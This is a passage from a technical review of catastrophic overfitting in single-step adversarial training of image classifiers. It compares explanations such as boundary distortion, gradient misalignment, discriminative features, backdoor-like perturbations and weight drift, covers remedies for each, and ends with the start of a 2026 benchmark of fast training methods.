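| The same, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% | 9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues described the method as just as effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates its results. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training in 2017 under a weaker test, but PGD training reached 50.7% with the same modern learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic. The method's clear advantage is speed. A 15-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the training images) reached 45% in six minutes, while PGD training needed 17 minutes for the same score.

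There is also good evidence that the robustness is real, at least on small networks. For handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method, which proves for each image whether any allowed change can alter the network's prediction. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of images as robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Masked gradients can't inflate these figures, because the proof doesn't use gradients.

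### The collapse

In two rows of the table, accuracy is good on clean images but 0.0% under PGD. These networks were fairly robust earlier in training but lost all of that robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Ordinary overfitting is a gap in accuracy between training and test images, whereas here the gap is between attacks. Even on the training images, the network still resists the attack it trains on while PGD fools it every time.

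Their stopgap was to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stop training when accuracy on the attacked batch suddenly dropped. This preserves much of the robustness, but ending training early leaves the network with a clean accuracy of about 71%.

They suspected that the training examples were too uniform, much as Song and colleagues had argued about FGSM examples at the corners of the L∞ ball. A step of 2ε from a random start carries every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, so after clipping it also ends at a corner. The network may then become robust only at these extreme values. In support of this, the changes PGD made to images tended to lie between zero and ε when the network had collapsed, but clustered near ε when it was healthy.

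Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation and rejected it. They started the attack at random corners of the L∞ ball and took a step of 1.5ε, so each pixel could change only by −ε, −ε/2, ε/2 or ε. Training did not collapse, and the best network scored 42.7% under PGD, the same as with uniform noise. They also computed the gradient at one random point and added the step to another. The perturbations stayed about as varied as before, but training collapsed sooner the further apart the two points were. So the network's protection doesn't seem to come from filling the whole range or from variety in itself. PGD does still make smaller changes, which is a reason to look inside the ball.

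### Right at both ends and wrong in between

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) records one collapse batch by batch, in a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with random-start FGSM (ε = 8/255, α = 1.25ε). The collapse began about 240 batches into the 71st epoch. Accuracy under seven-step PGD fell towards zero while accuracy under FGSM rose. At the same time, the average size of PGD's perturbations shrank, and the squared length of the loss gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value.

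They then plotted the loss around one training image of a dog, with the direction of the FGSM perturbation on one axis and a random direction on the other.

- Before the collapse, the surface is smooth and the network labels the full FGSM example correctly.
- Right after the network trains on that example, a strip of wrong predictions appears between the clean image and the example. Both ends are still correct.
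- As training continues, the strip widens into a large region and the surface becomes sharply curved. The full FGSM example is now very safely a dog, and much smaller changes in the same direction are not.

Kim and colleagues called this decision boundary distortion. It violates the usual assumption that a larger perturbation makes a stronger attack.

A made-up curve shows how this defeats FGSM. Let k be the share of the full FGSM step, from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the full step. Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class, relative to its closest rival, is

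s(k) = 1 − 8k(1 − k)

A negative score means a wrong label. On the clean image (k = 0), the score is 1 and the slope is −8, so FGSM's linear assumption predicts a score of 1 − 8 = −7 after the full step (k = 1). The actual score there is 1, the same as on the clean image. The score is negative from about k = 0.15 to k = 0.85, so the decision boundary has moved to within 15% of the full step from the image. PGD with quarter-size steps reaches a score of −0.5 after one step and −1 after two, where the slope is zero and it stops. FGSM training includes none of these misclassified points because it keeps supplying the point at k = 1, which the network already classifies correctly.

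The failed prediction is measurable on real networks. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in the preprint of the same paper, subtracted the predicted rise in loss from the actual rise:

γ = L(x + δ) − L(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁, where δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

γ is zero if the loss is linear along the step. Its average over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images became negative when training collapsed, meaning that the full step raised the loss by less than the linear estimate from the gradient.

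### Measuring distortion over a whole dataset

To check more than a few pictures, Kim and colleagues defined a measure of distortion, d. Let N be the set of images that the network classifies correctly both when clean and after the full FGSM step. Let D be the set of images that it gets wrong at x + kδ for some k strictly between 0 and 1. Then

d = |D ∩ N| / |N|

Suppose that the network classifies 800 out of 1,000 images correctly at both ends of their paths, but gets 600 of these wrong somewhere in between. Then d = 600/800 = 0.75. The other 200 images don't count. Kim and colleagues tested 100 points per image, so they could miss a very narrow strip of misclassified points.

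The distortion measure d covers only images that the network still classifies correctly after the full FGSM step, so d can be zero even for a network that FGSM fools on almost every image. A low d therefore does not by itself indicate robustness, though a high d is a sign of trouble.

In the 200-epoch run, d and robustness moved in opposite directions. Distortion first appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD on the training images dropped sharply. From epoch 45 to epoch 72, the distortion was gone and robustness was back. Distortion then returned, and the network lost its robustness for the rest of the run. Networks trained with two-step PGD or with TRADES never showed distortion, and their accuracy under PGD on the training images climbed to nearly 100%. The recovery in the middle of the run is the strongest evidence that distortion and robustness are linked, since two quantities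 that both drift with training time would be unlikely to reverse together.

### Training on the first mistake

The remedy that Kim and colleagues proposed keeps the one-step direction and chooses a different length for each image. For an image x and a chosen number of checkpoints, c:

1. Compute the random-start FGSM perturbation δ as usual.
2. Classify the points x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, and so on up to x + δ.
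3. Train on the first of these points that the network gets wrong. If it gets them all right, train on x + δ.

If the network misclassifies the random starting point, training uses the clean image. The network has to classify that point anyway to get the gradient. On the made-up curve with c = 3, the first checkpoint, k = 1/3, has a score of −0.78, so training uses that checkpoint, which lies in the strip that FGSM steps over.

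The checks take little compute because they need only forward passes, with no gradients to compute or store. If a forward pass and a backward pass each count as one unit, plain FGSM training takes 4 units per batch, the remedy with c checks takes c + 4, and two-step PGD training takes 6. By this count, the remedy should be slower than two-step PGD when c exceeds 2, but in practice it was slightly faster even at c = 4, because passes without gradients allow larger batches.

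Early in training the network misclassifies nearly every image, so most examples are clean ones, and the average perturbation grows as the network improves. The remedy might therefore work just by increasing ε gradually. To test this, Kim and colleagues recorded the remedy's average perturbation size in each epoch and used those values as ε in random-start FGSM training, but training still collapsed. A uniform schedule changes every image by the same amount, and an average of 6/255 could mean that half the images need 4/255 and half need 8/255. For an image with a strip of errors around 4/255, a step of 6/255 may still land beyond the strip. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives another reason to treat images differently, because training on images with large gradients collapsed first when the step size grew.

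The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three runs, measured on test images after all 200 epochs. PGD again uses 50 steps and 10 random starts. Gradient alignment is a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points pointing the same way.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 83.9% | 44.3% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
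| Checkpoints, c = 2 | 86.8% | 48.3% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Checkpoints, c = 3 | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Checkpoints, c = 4 | 87.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| Four-step PGD | 86.0% | 49.6% | 36.7% | 35.4% | 6.7 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |
| TRADES | 85.3% | 50.7% | 39.3% | 38.6% | 15.1 |

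The collapsed network in the first row classified attacked images better than clean ones, much like the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the network already got right, overall accuracy was 84.4%. The other 10.7 points of its accuracy on attacked images came from images that it got wrong until FGSM changed them. Testing on examples transferred from an undefended network would not have exposed the collapse either, since accuracy on those was 80.8%.

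The remedy prevents the collapse and takes only 0.7 hours more than plain random-start FGSM at c = 3. However, it has little practical advantage over two-step PGD. It saves about half an hour but scores 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack, and that difference is uncertain because results vary by around two points between runs. Its accuracy on test images is also far below the "nearly 100%" it reached under PGD on the training images, so ordinary overfitting was still a large problem once the catastrophic kind was gone. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, random-start FGSM collapsed after epoch 49 and ended at 0.0% under PGD, while the remedy scored 7.8% and two-step PGD scored 10.3%.

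Other groups have found much the same balance. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, reran the checkpoint method on CIFAR-10 with 30 epochs of fine-tuning. At ε = 8/255 it scored 39.7% under AutoAttack, against 36.0% for random-start FGSM and 44.1% for two-step PGD. At ε = 16/255, with 12 checkpoints, it scored 15.0% under AutoAttack and only 33.2% on clean images. Two-step PGD took less time to train at that radius and scored higher on both, with 16.5% under AutoAttack and 63.2% on clean images. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that a larger training radius could help the checkpoint method but not random-start FGSM, and that the checkpoint method was less robust than the paper's own method. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, likewise measured high clean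 accuracy and low AutoAttack scores. This pattern probably comes from training on the first mistake, which is often a much milder example than the worst one in the perturbation set.

### Is the distortion a cause or a symptom?

Kim and colleagues concluded in their 2020 preprint that distortion leads to catastrophic overfitting, but the published paper suggests only that it might. Their best evidence is the remedy, which eliminates the collapse by changing the length of the attack step while keeping its direction. They therefore argued that the step's fixed length causes the problem, not its direction. The failed ε schedule supports this argument because it rules out the smaller average perturbation as the reason the remedy works.

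But one result in the preprint doesn't fit. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM training with gradient alignment collapsed at epoch 67. By epoch 89 its distortion had fallen to 0%, yet accuracy under PGD was still close to zero. A network can therefore lack robustness even when its measured distortion is zero. The blind spot in d may account for this, because the final network classified only 3.8% of test images correctly under FGSM, which would leave very few images to count.

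Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli looked at which came first. They trained a network on plain FGSM, without a random start. They then went back to epoch 12, just before its collapse, and followed the next four epochs (784 batches) closely, testing the network with PGD and with FGSM perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of full length.

| Batches | Accuracy under PGD | FGSM perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Still robust | Longer ones do more damage |
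| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | All three lengths lose their effect |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | The shortest becomes the most damaging |

In this run, the network had already lost its PGD robustness when short FGSM steps began to cause errors. During the middle stage, it became more robust at every tested length along the FGSM direction, while PGD found errors in other directions. After the third stage, the familiar distortion was present, with the lowest accuracy at about 20% of the full step. With one measurement per epoch, these changes would look almost simultaneous. Kim and colleagues saw distortion rise together with the collapse in their batch-by-batch record, but they used a random start and tested 100 lengths, so the two runs are not directly comparable. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested three lengths and could have missed narrow strips of errors between them, but those strips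 would have to be present for nearly every image to explain an accuracy of zero under PGD.

### The same collapse with a different boundary

In the stronger counterexample, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network at ε = 8/255 on a one-step L∞ version of DeepFool, which approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps 2% past it. Unlike FGSM, DeepFool gives each image its own step length.

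Training on one-step DeepFool also collapsed, but more slowly. Accuracy under PGD began to fall at around epoch 36 and reached zero at around epoch 65, whereas the FGSM run collapsed in about one epoch. The network became increasingly resistant to one-step DeepFool, as the other had to FGSM, but its boundary looked different. No new strip of errors appeared along the attack direction, and longer perturbations remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout. One-step DeepFool failed because its steps had become too short to reach the boundary.

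The formula for the step suggests why. One-step DeepFool divides the score by the size of its gradient, so a steeper slope at the image makes the step shorter. On the made-up curve, the score is 1 and the slope is −8, so DeepFool estimates that the boundary is at k = 1/8. The score there is still 0.125 because the curve has started to flatten, and the extra 2% isn't enough to bring it to zero. The attack would fail this way even if the curve never turned back up. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the gradient at the image grew suddenly in both networks, though it ended up almost ten times larger after FGSM training.

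The average L2 margin, estimated with the full multi-step version of DeepFool, also dropped at the collapse in both networks, and it dropped further in the FGSM network. In both cases, the boundary moves closer to the images while the loss surface bends in whatever way makes the training attack miss the boundary, so a fixed-length attack overshoots it and an adjustable-length attack falls short. On this evidence, boundary distortion is the form catastrophic overfitting takes under FGSM, and probably not its general cause.

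Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had no full explanation, but they found that random-start FGSM works better without the final clipping. Removing the clipping lets the perturbation follow the gradient's signs more closely. It raised accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 47.6% at ε = 8/255 and kept training stable up to 11/255, compared with 8/255 with clipping.

### What changes before the collapse

More recent measurements also suggest that the training attack's direction diverges from PGD's before robustness is lost. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness to PGD then vanished within 75 batches. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts had earlier found a related change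 in the gradient, with more than 30% of its signs flipping between an image and its FGSM copy in collapsed networks, compared with as few as 10% in robust ones.

This is evidence against the view that only the length of the step matters. It is still consistent with the success of the checkpoint remedy, because training on errors close to the image may keep the surface from bending, which would keep the direction useful.

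Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier batches, which was still robust. Moving gradually from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing that loss does almost nothing to push the weights back. They could still drift back by chance, which might be what happened at epoch 45 in Kim and colleagues' run. Images also lost robustness at more varied times than the sudden drop suggests. About 16% of the initially robust images lost it at least 100 batches before the median one, and images with a small lead for the correct class tended to lose it first.

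The cause is still disputed. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular label. They found that collapsed networks respond to patterns that distinguish the classes and work across many images. If FGSM's perturbations act as such patterns, that would explain how an attack could raise a network's accuracy from 84.5% to 95.1%.

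## Five experiments on why single-step training collapses

Experiments support at least five explanations of catastrophic overfitting, including the backdoor comparison by Zhao and colleagues. They examine the loss around each image, the features in the training data, single layers, the perturbations, and the path of the weights during training. Because these are different parts of the problem, several of the explanations could be true at once. The explanations conflict on two points: whether training causes the collapse or only fails to prevent it, and whether FGSM perturbations start to reveal the class or just stop working.

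### Gradients that stop agreeing

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion first looked into why a random start helps FGSM training. Wong and colleagues had credited the greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out that noise followed by a step and clipping also makes the average perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values and a step of size α, the root-mean-square L2 length is

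√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

At the usual step size of α = 1.25ε, random-start perturbations have a length of about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At ε = 8/255, this is about the length of plain FGSM perturbations with a step of 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for random-start training and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping.

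A shorter step helps because the error of FGSM's linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the length. To track how linear the loss is, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment:

alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ), with η uniform noise between −ε and ε in each pixel

If the loss is linear throughout the perturbation set, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst change exactly. The alignment is near 0 if the gradient at the image is almost no help in predicting the gradient nearby. In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. In the same epoch, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

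They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides over the image, computing one output for each patch. During the collapse, one filter became a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

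The network replaces negative filter outputs with zero, so patches with negative outputs contribute nothing to the gradient. On clean images the edge detector's output was mostly negative, but slight noise made it positive in nearly half of the patches. Suppose that 4 of 100 patches have positive outputs in the clean image, 50 do after noise is added, 2 do in both cases, and all carry equal weight. The cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is then 2/√(4 × 50) ≈ 0.14. FGSM computes its step from the 4 patches, but the network's response after the step depends mostly on other patches.

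The remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss:

λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so the network can't lower it just by shrinking the gradients. The results below are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 without early stopping.

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
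|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

Even two-step PGD training collapsed in some runs at the larger radius, and adding GradAlign raised its average to 29.8%. The GradAlign penalty makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM because each update has to differentiate through a gradient.

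GradAlign is less dependable than it looks in this table. When Zhao and colleagues ran it at ε = 16/255, all three runs collapsed to 0.0% accuracy under PGD. They used a slightly different network, and the choice of λ may also matter, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw some runs collapse when λ was too small.

Their perturbation-length argument has an exception too. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM, which takes longer steps, reached 20.6%. They didn't repeat these runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

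The larger gap is that low alignment explains why FGSM fails but not why alignment falls. A deep network starts training with an alignment of about 0.85, so something during training must destroy it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the drop in deep networks.

### Provoking the collapse with added patterns

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, suspected that the cause lies partly in the data. Robust features are hard to learn, and a collapse would let the network do without them. Nobody can cleanly separate robust from non-robust features in real photographs, so the team added features of their own:

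x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is a fixed pattern for class y, with a value of +1 or −1 in each pixel, and β sets its strength. The patterns are coarse, like the large-scale light and dark areas of natural images. The team then ran plain FGSM training at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, two values at which it does not collapse on the original CIFAR-10.

The network ignored the patterns when their strength, β, was much smaller than ε. When β was much larger than ε, the network relied on the patterns alone and was highly robust. When β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

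An attacker can subtract up to ε of the pattern, and the photograph may already contain some of another class's pattern. For a two-class version under L2, the paper proves that a classifier using only the pattern is robust if β ≥ ε + γ, where γ is the largest amount by which the original image can count for or against the pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, only 2/255 of the pattern is certain to remain after the attack, and the photograph can easily cancel that. In this middle range, the network therefore has to combine the pattern with features of the photograph.

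To find out which features the networks used, the team tested them on images with the right patterns, no patterns, and the patterns of other classes. An ordinary network used only the patterns, while a PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then behaved like the ordinary one.

The curvature of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over 100 training images) rose steeply under both kinds of adversarial training. Under PGD it then levelled off, but under FGSM it jumped at the collapse and ended about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that a network has to become more nonlinear to combine the two kinds of features. PGD training limits the curvature that results, but FGSM training does not. Once the curvature is high enough to make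 the FGSM attack fail, nothing stops the network from relying on the easy patterns.

The control experiment is the best part of the argument. Before adding the patterns, the team removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with them, setting γ to zero. The patterns were just as easy to learn, but the network no longer had to combine them with anything. None of the tested combinations of β and ε caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

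The team also induced the collapse on four other image datasets, with a larger network, with random patterns, and under the L2 norm. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the loss became so curved that PGD failed to find adversarial examples too, and only AutoAttack revealed that the network was not robust.

Changing the training data sometimes helps, as expected if the data are partly responsible for the collapse. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised the PGD accuracy of FGSM training at ε = 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 81.1%. At ε = 16/255, PGD accuracy stayed at 0.0%. GradAlign and N-FGSM, a version of FGSM with extra noise, also prevented the collapse on images with added patterns, though some pattern strengths required stronger settings. N-FGSM prevents the collapse with larger perturbations, which is evidence that perturbation length alone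 does not explain it.

The experiments establish that the added patterns cause the collapse. For natural photographs, the evidence is by analogy. Curvature changes in the same way, but nobody has identified the features that play the same role as the added patterns.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers some indirect support. Wei and colleagues studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and scored how similarly a network's features contribute to its output for different classes. With PGD training at ε = 8/255, the score peaked at 25.6 and fell to 9.0 by the end of a long run. After a collapse in single-step training, it was 2.1. The network had almost entirely stopped using shared features, as one would expect if it falls back on easier cues. But Wei and colleagues computed the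 score on attacked images, where a collapsed network fails anyway, so the low score may be a consequence of the collapse.

### Fragile early layers

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) examines where in the network the damage occurs. Throughout single-step training, the researchers added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time (layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and measured how much the loss changed. A large change means the output depends on the exact weights of that layer. During the collapse, the layers changed in different ways, and the early ones were more prone to distortion.

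The paper attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", cues that withstand the training attack without making the network robust to others. Its remedy, Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), perturbs the weights during training by amounts adapted to each layer to prevent these shortcuts from forming. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, training with LAP gives 19.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.7% on clean images at ε = 16/255.

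Adding noise to the weights can show where a network is fragile, but not what the fragile weights detect. The four-filter network suggests one candidate, an edge detector that reacts to fine noise, but that network has only one convolutional layer, so the detector could hardly have appeared anywhere else. Early layers may also look fragile because any error in them passes through all the later ones. Tracking each layer throughout training partly controls for this.

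Pan, by contrast, found most of the change in the later layers. When a plain FGSM run collapsed, the eight weight tensors that changed most were all in the last two of the network's four stages and accounted for 58% of the total squared change. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the late layers of such networks contain most of the weights, and a small change in an early layer can have large effects.

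Attempts to repair collapsed networks suggest that the damage is spread through the network. Pan restored the 20% of tensors that had changed most to their state before the collapse. This raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues tried to repair collapsed random-start networks by training them on clean images for one epoch before continuing. Updating the whole network worked in all three runs, but updating only the first layers failed in all three. So even if the damage starts in the early layers, fixing only those layers does not seem to be enough.

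### Perturbations that reveal the class

Zhao and colleagues reasoned that if FGSM perturbations act as a backdoor trigger, the perturbations for one class should have something in common, and suppressing it should prevent the collapse. They kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class t:

m_t ← 0.9 · m_t + 0.1 · (average of s over the images of class t in the batch)

where s is the sign of the loss gradient in each pixel. They then added the term −0.01 · ‖s − m_t‖₂ to the training loss. The loss is now lower when an image's perturbation differs from the typical one for its class, so training discourages any pattern that the class shares.

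Their second remedy came from the weights. Collapsed networks had outliers, weights far from the average size in their layer. With w̄ the mean absolute weight of a layer, the penalty on each convolutional weight w is essentially

exp( |w − w̄| / w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

For a weight w̄ away from the average, the penalty multiplies the deviation by about 0.0001, so it barely affects the weight. For a weight 12w̄ away, the factor is about 7.4.

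The table gives results at the end of training for CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the class-pattern constraint | 73.3% | 44.2% | 21.0% | 14.8% |
| With the weight-outlier penalty | 74.8% | 46.8% | 22.7% | 15.7% |

The constraint also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 and in a second network. Both remedies worked for FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from an average of the image's earlier perturbations, and reached 22.2% under AutoAttack with that method. Simpler ways to limit the weights did worse. Ordinary L2 regularisation did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights left training unstable.

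The weight-outlier penalty also helps with training on "unlearnable" data, which are photographs with small class-specific patterns added so that networks learn the patterns instead of the photographs. At a pattern strength of 6/255, ordinary training on such data gave 10.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the penalty raised this to 86.5%. A remedy for catastrophic overfitting thus stopped networks from relying on patterns that do reveal the class. At a strength of 8/255, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.6%.

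The class-pattern test is less conclusive than it looks because the constraint makes perturbations less alike within each class but also changes the gradients in general, as GradAlign does. The experiment did not include a similar constraint that ignored the classes for comparison. The formula also leaves unclear whether the term influences the weights. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so the term can influence them only if the program replaces the sign with something smoother during the update.

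Another of their measurements fits the backdoor account poorly. In the healthy network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, but in the collapsed one they overlapped completely. If the perturbations revealed the class after the collapse, they should have become easier to tell apart, but they became harder. Zhao and colleagues respond that the class pattern is only a small part of each perturbation, which would make it a weak trigger. That is possible but hard to confirm until someone extracts the pattern, which they leave to future work.

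### Weights that leave and an average that stays

To follow the collapse in the weights themselves, Pan saved two versions of a plain FGSM network every 100 batches: the current weights w and their running average w̄, which every batch updates by

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The weight average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11% under PGD and rose from 73% to 80% on clean images. The accuracy of the averaged weights under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

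Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but most of the robustness disappeared about 60% to 80% of the way along. The loss was no better at the collapsed end, so in Pan's account the weights drifted there.

The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it seem. Pan's training softens the labels, so the target confidence in the correct class is only about 64%. With ten classes, a perfect network then still has a loss of about 1.4, and one that guesses has a loss of 2.3. Training can influence only the part of the loss between these values, and 7.5% of the total is a considerably larger share of that part.

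The remedy uses the running average of the weights, which remains stable. After each epoch, the program measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the running average and continues training. It allows at most five resets, with at least three epochs between them. The check adds no computation because the training procedure already runs this test to choose its final network.

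Pan added resets to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With resets, all four stayed robust and averaged 50.5%.

Those four runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because only one triggered a reset. Two random seeds collapsed without the safeguard. One of them did not collapse with it, but no reset took place in that run, so the difference must be due to chance. Pan notes that merely adding measurements can change which runs collapse.

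The experiments on the one run that needed resets are more convincing. Resetting it at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave 50.0%. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later, when the damage had already affected the average, and the run ended at 7.9%.

The reset does not work for plain FGSM training. Training with resets ended at 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what the averaged weights reach without resets (37.3%). When resets were unlimited, the program made 68 in 100 epochs.

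Averaging largely cancels out harmful movement of the weights if that movement has no preferred direction. If the weights keep moving the same way, the average follows about 2,000 batches behind, and each reset returns to a worse place. Pan concludes that plain FGSM training persistently pushes the weights in one direction, and that the extra penalties in the other method suppress this bias. Published training records are consistent with a delay. In all nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs where the records allow a comparison, the average also collapsed, between 1 and 29 epochs after the weights. On CIFAR-10, it did so in only 4 of 11 runs before training ended.

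### Where the explanations conflict

Many of these findings are consistent with each other. Added patterns push a network to become more nonlinear, which lowers gradient alignment and makes FGSM fail. This may happen in the fragile early layers. The outlier weights also fit this explanation, since in the four-filter network the edge detector and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the rest.

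Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues disagree with Pan about what drives the collapse. They describe it as a shortcut, which implies that the network benefits from it. Pan describes aimless weight drift, having found no better training loss at the end of the path. But Pan measured that path in plain FGSM training, where the reset fails because the drift has a direction. Three plain FGSM runs also collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which would be surprising if the weights were drifting at random. For plain FGSM, a weak but steady push seems more likely. The flat loss would then explain why training doesn't reverse the collapse, but not why it starts. Aimless drift is more plausible for Pan's own method, where chance decided which runs collapsed.

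Restarting training many times from one healthy checkpoint, with the images in a different order each time, would help show whether training pushes the weights toward collapse or they drift there. If the weights move in the same direction every time, training is pushing them, but if they scatter and many runs never collapse, they are drifting.

The other disagreement is about what the training attack does after the collapse. In the backdoor account, FGSM adds a pattern that helps the network recognise the class. Pan holds that the attack no longer has any effect, so the network is in practice training on clean images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that FGSM perturbations became noise. Before the collapse, the perturbations partly matched the patterns that the team had added, but afterwards they matched them no better than random vectors would. However, the team compared the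 perturbations only with those patterns. The perturbations also shifted towards fine detail, which could contain a trigger.

Accuracy figures are also inconclusive. FGSM raised accuracy by more than 10 points in the collapsed network that Kim and colleagues tested, which an attack with no effect could not do. But only one of four collapsed random-start networks that Zhao and colleagues trained at ε = 16/255 was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, with 47.4% against 39.4% on CIFAR-100.

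A direct test would be to take the perturbations that a collapsed network produces for dogs and add them to pictures of cats. If the perturbations are triggers, the network should start to classify the cats as dogs. If the attack has merely stopped working, the network should still classify most of them as cats.

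## The 2026 benchmark of fast training methods

By 2026, researchers had proposed many remedies for catastrophic overfitting, but it was hard to tell which worked best because their papers used different networks, training lengths and settings. Public leaderboards were little help, because their top entries also differ in network size and some were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark, which compares more than twenty training methods under the same conditions.

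### The protocol

Pan and Yao rewrote every method in one codebase and trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with three random seeds per dataset. Every network has 18 layers and is residual, which is small by current standards. Each trains for 100 epochs on softened labels, without outside images. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) report that the radius is 8/255 on both CIFAR sets in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, which they updated after running their own method through the benchmark's code.

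During training, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images (1,000 for each CIFAR set and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) and keeps the best checkpoint. The final tests use PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and a newer attack called CR.

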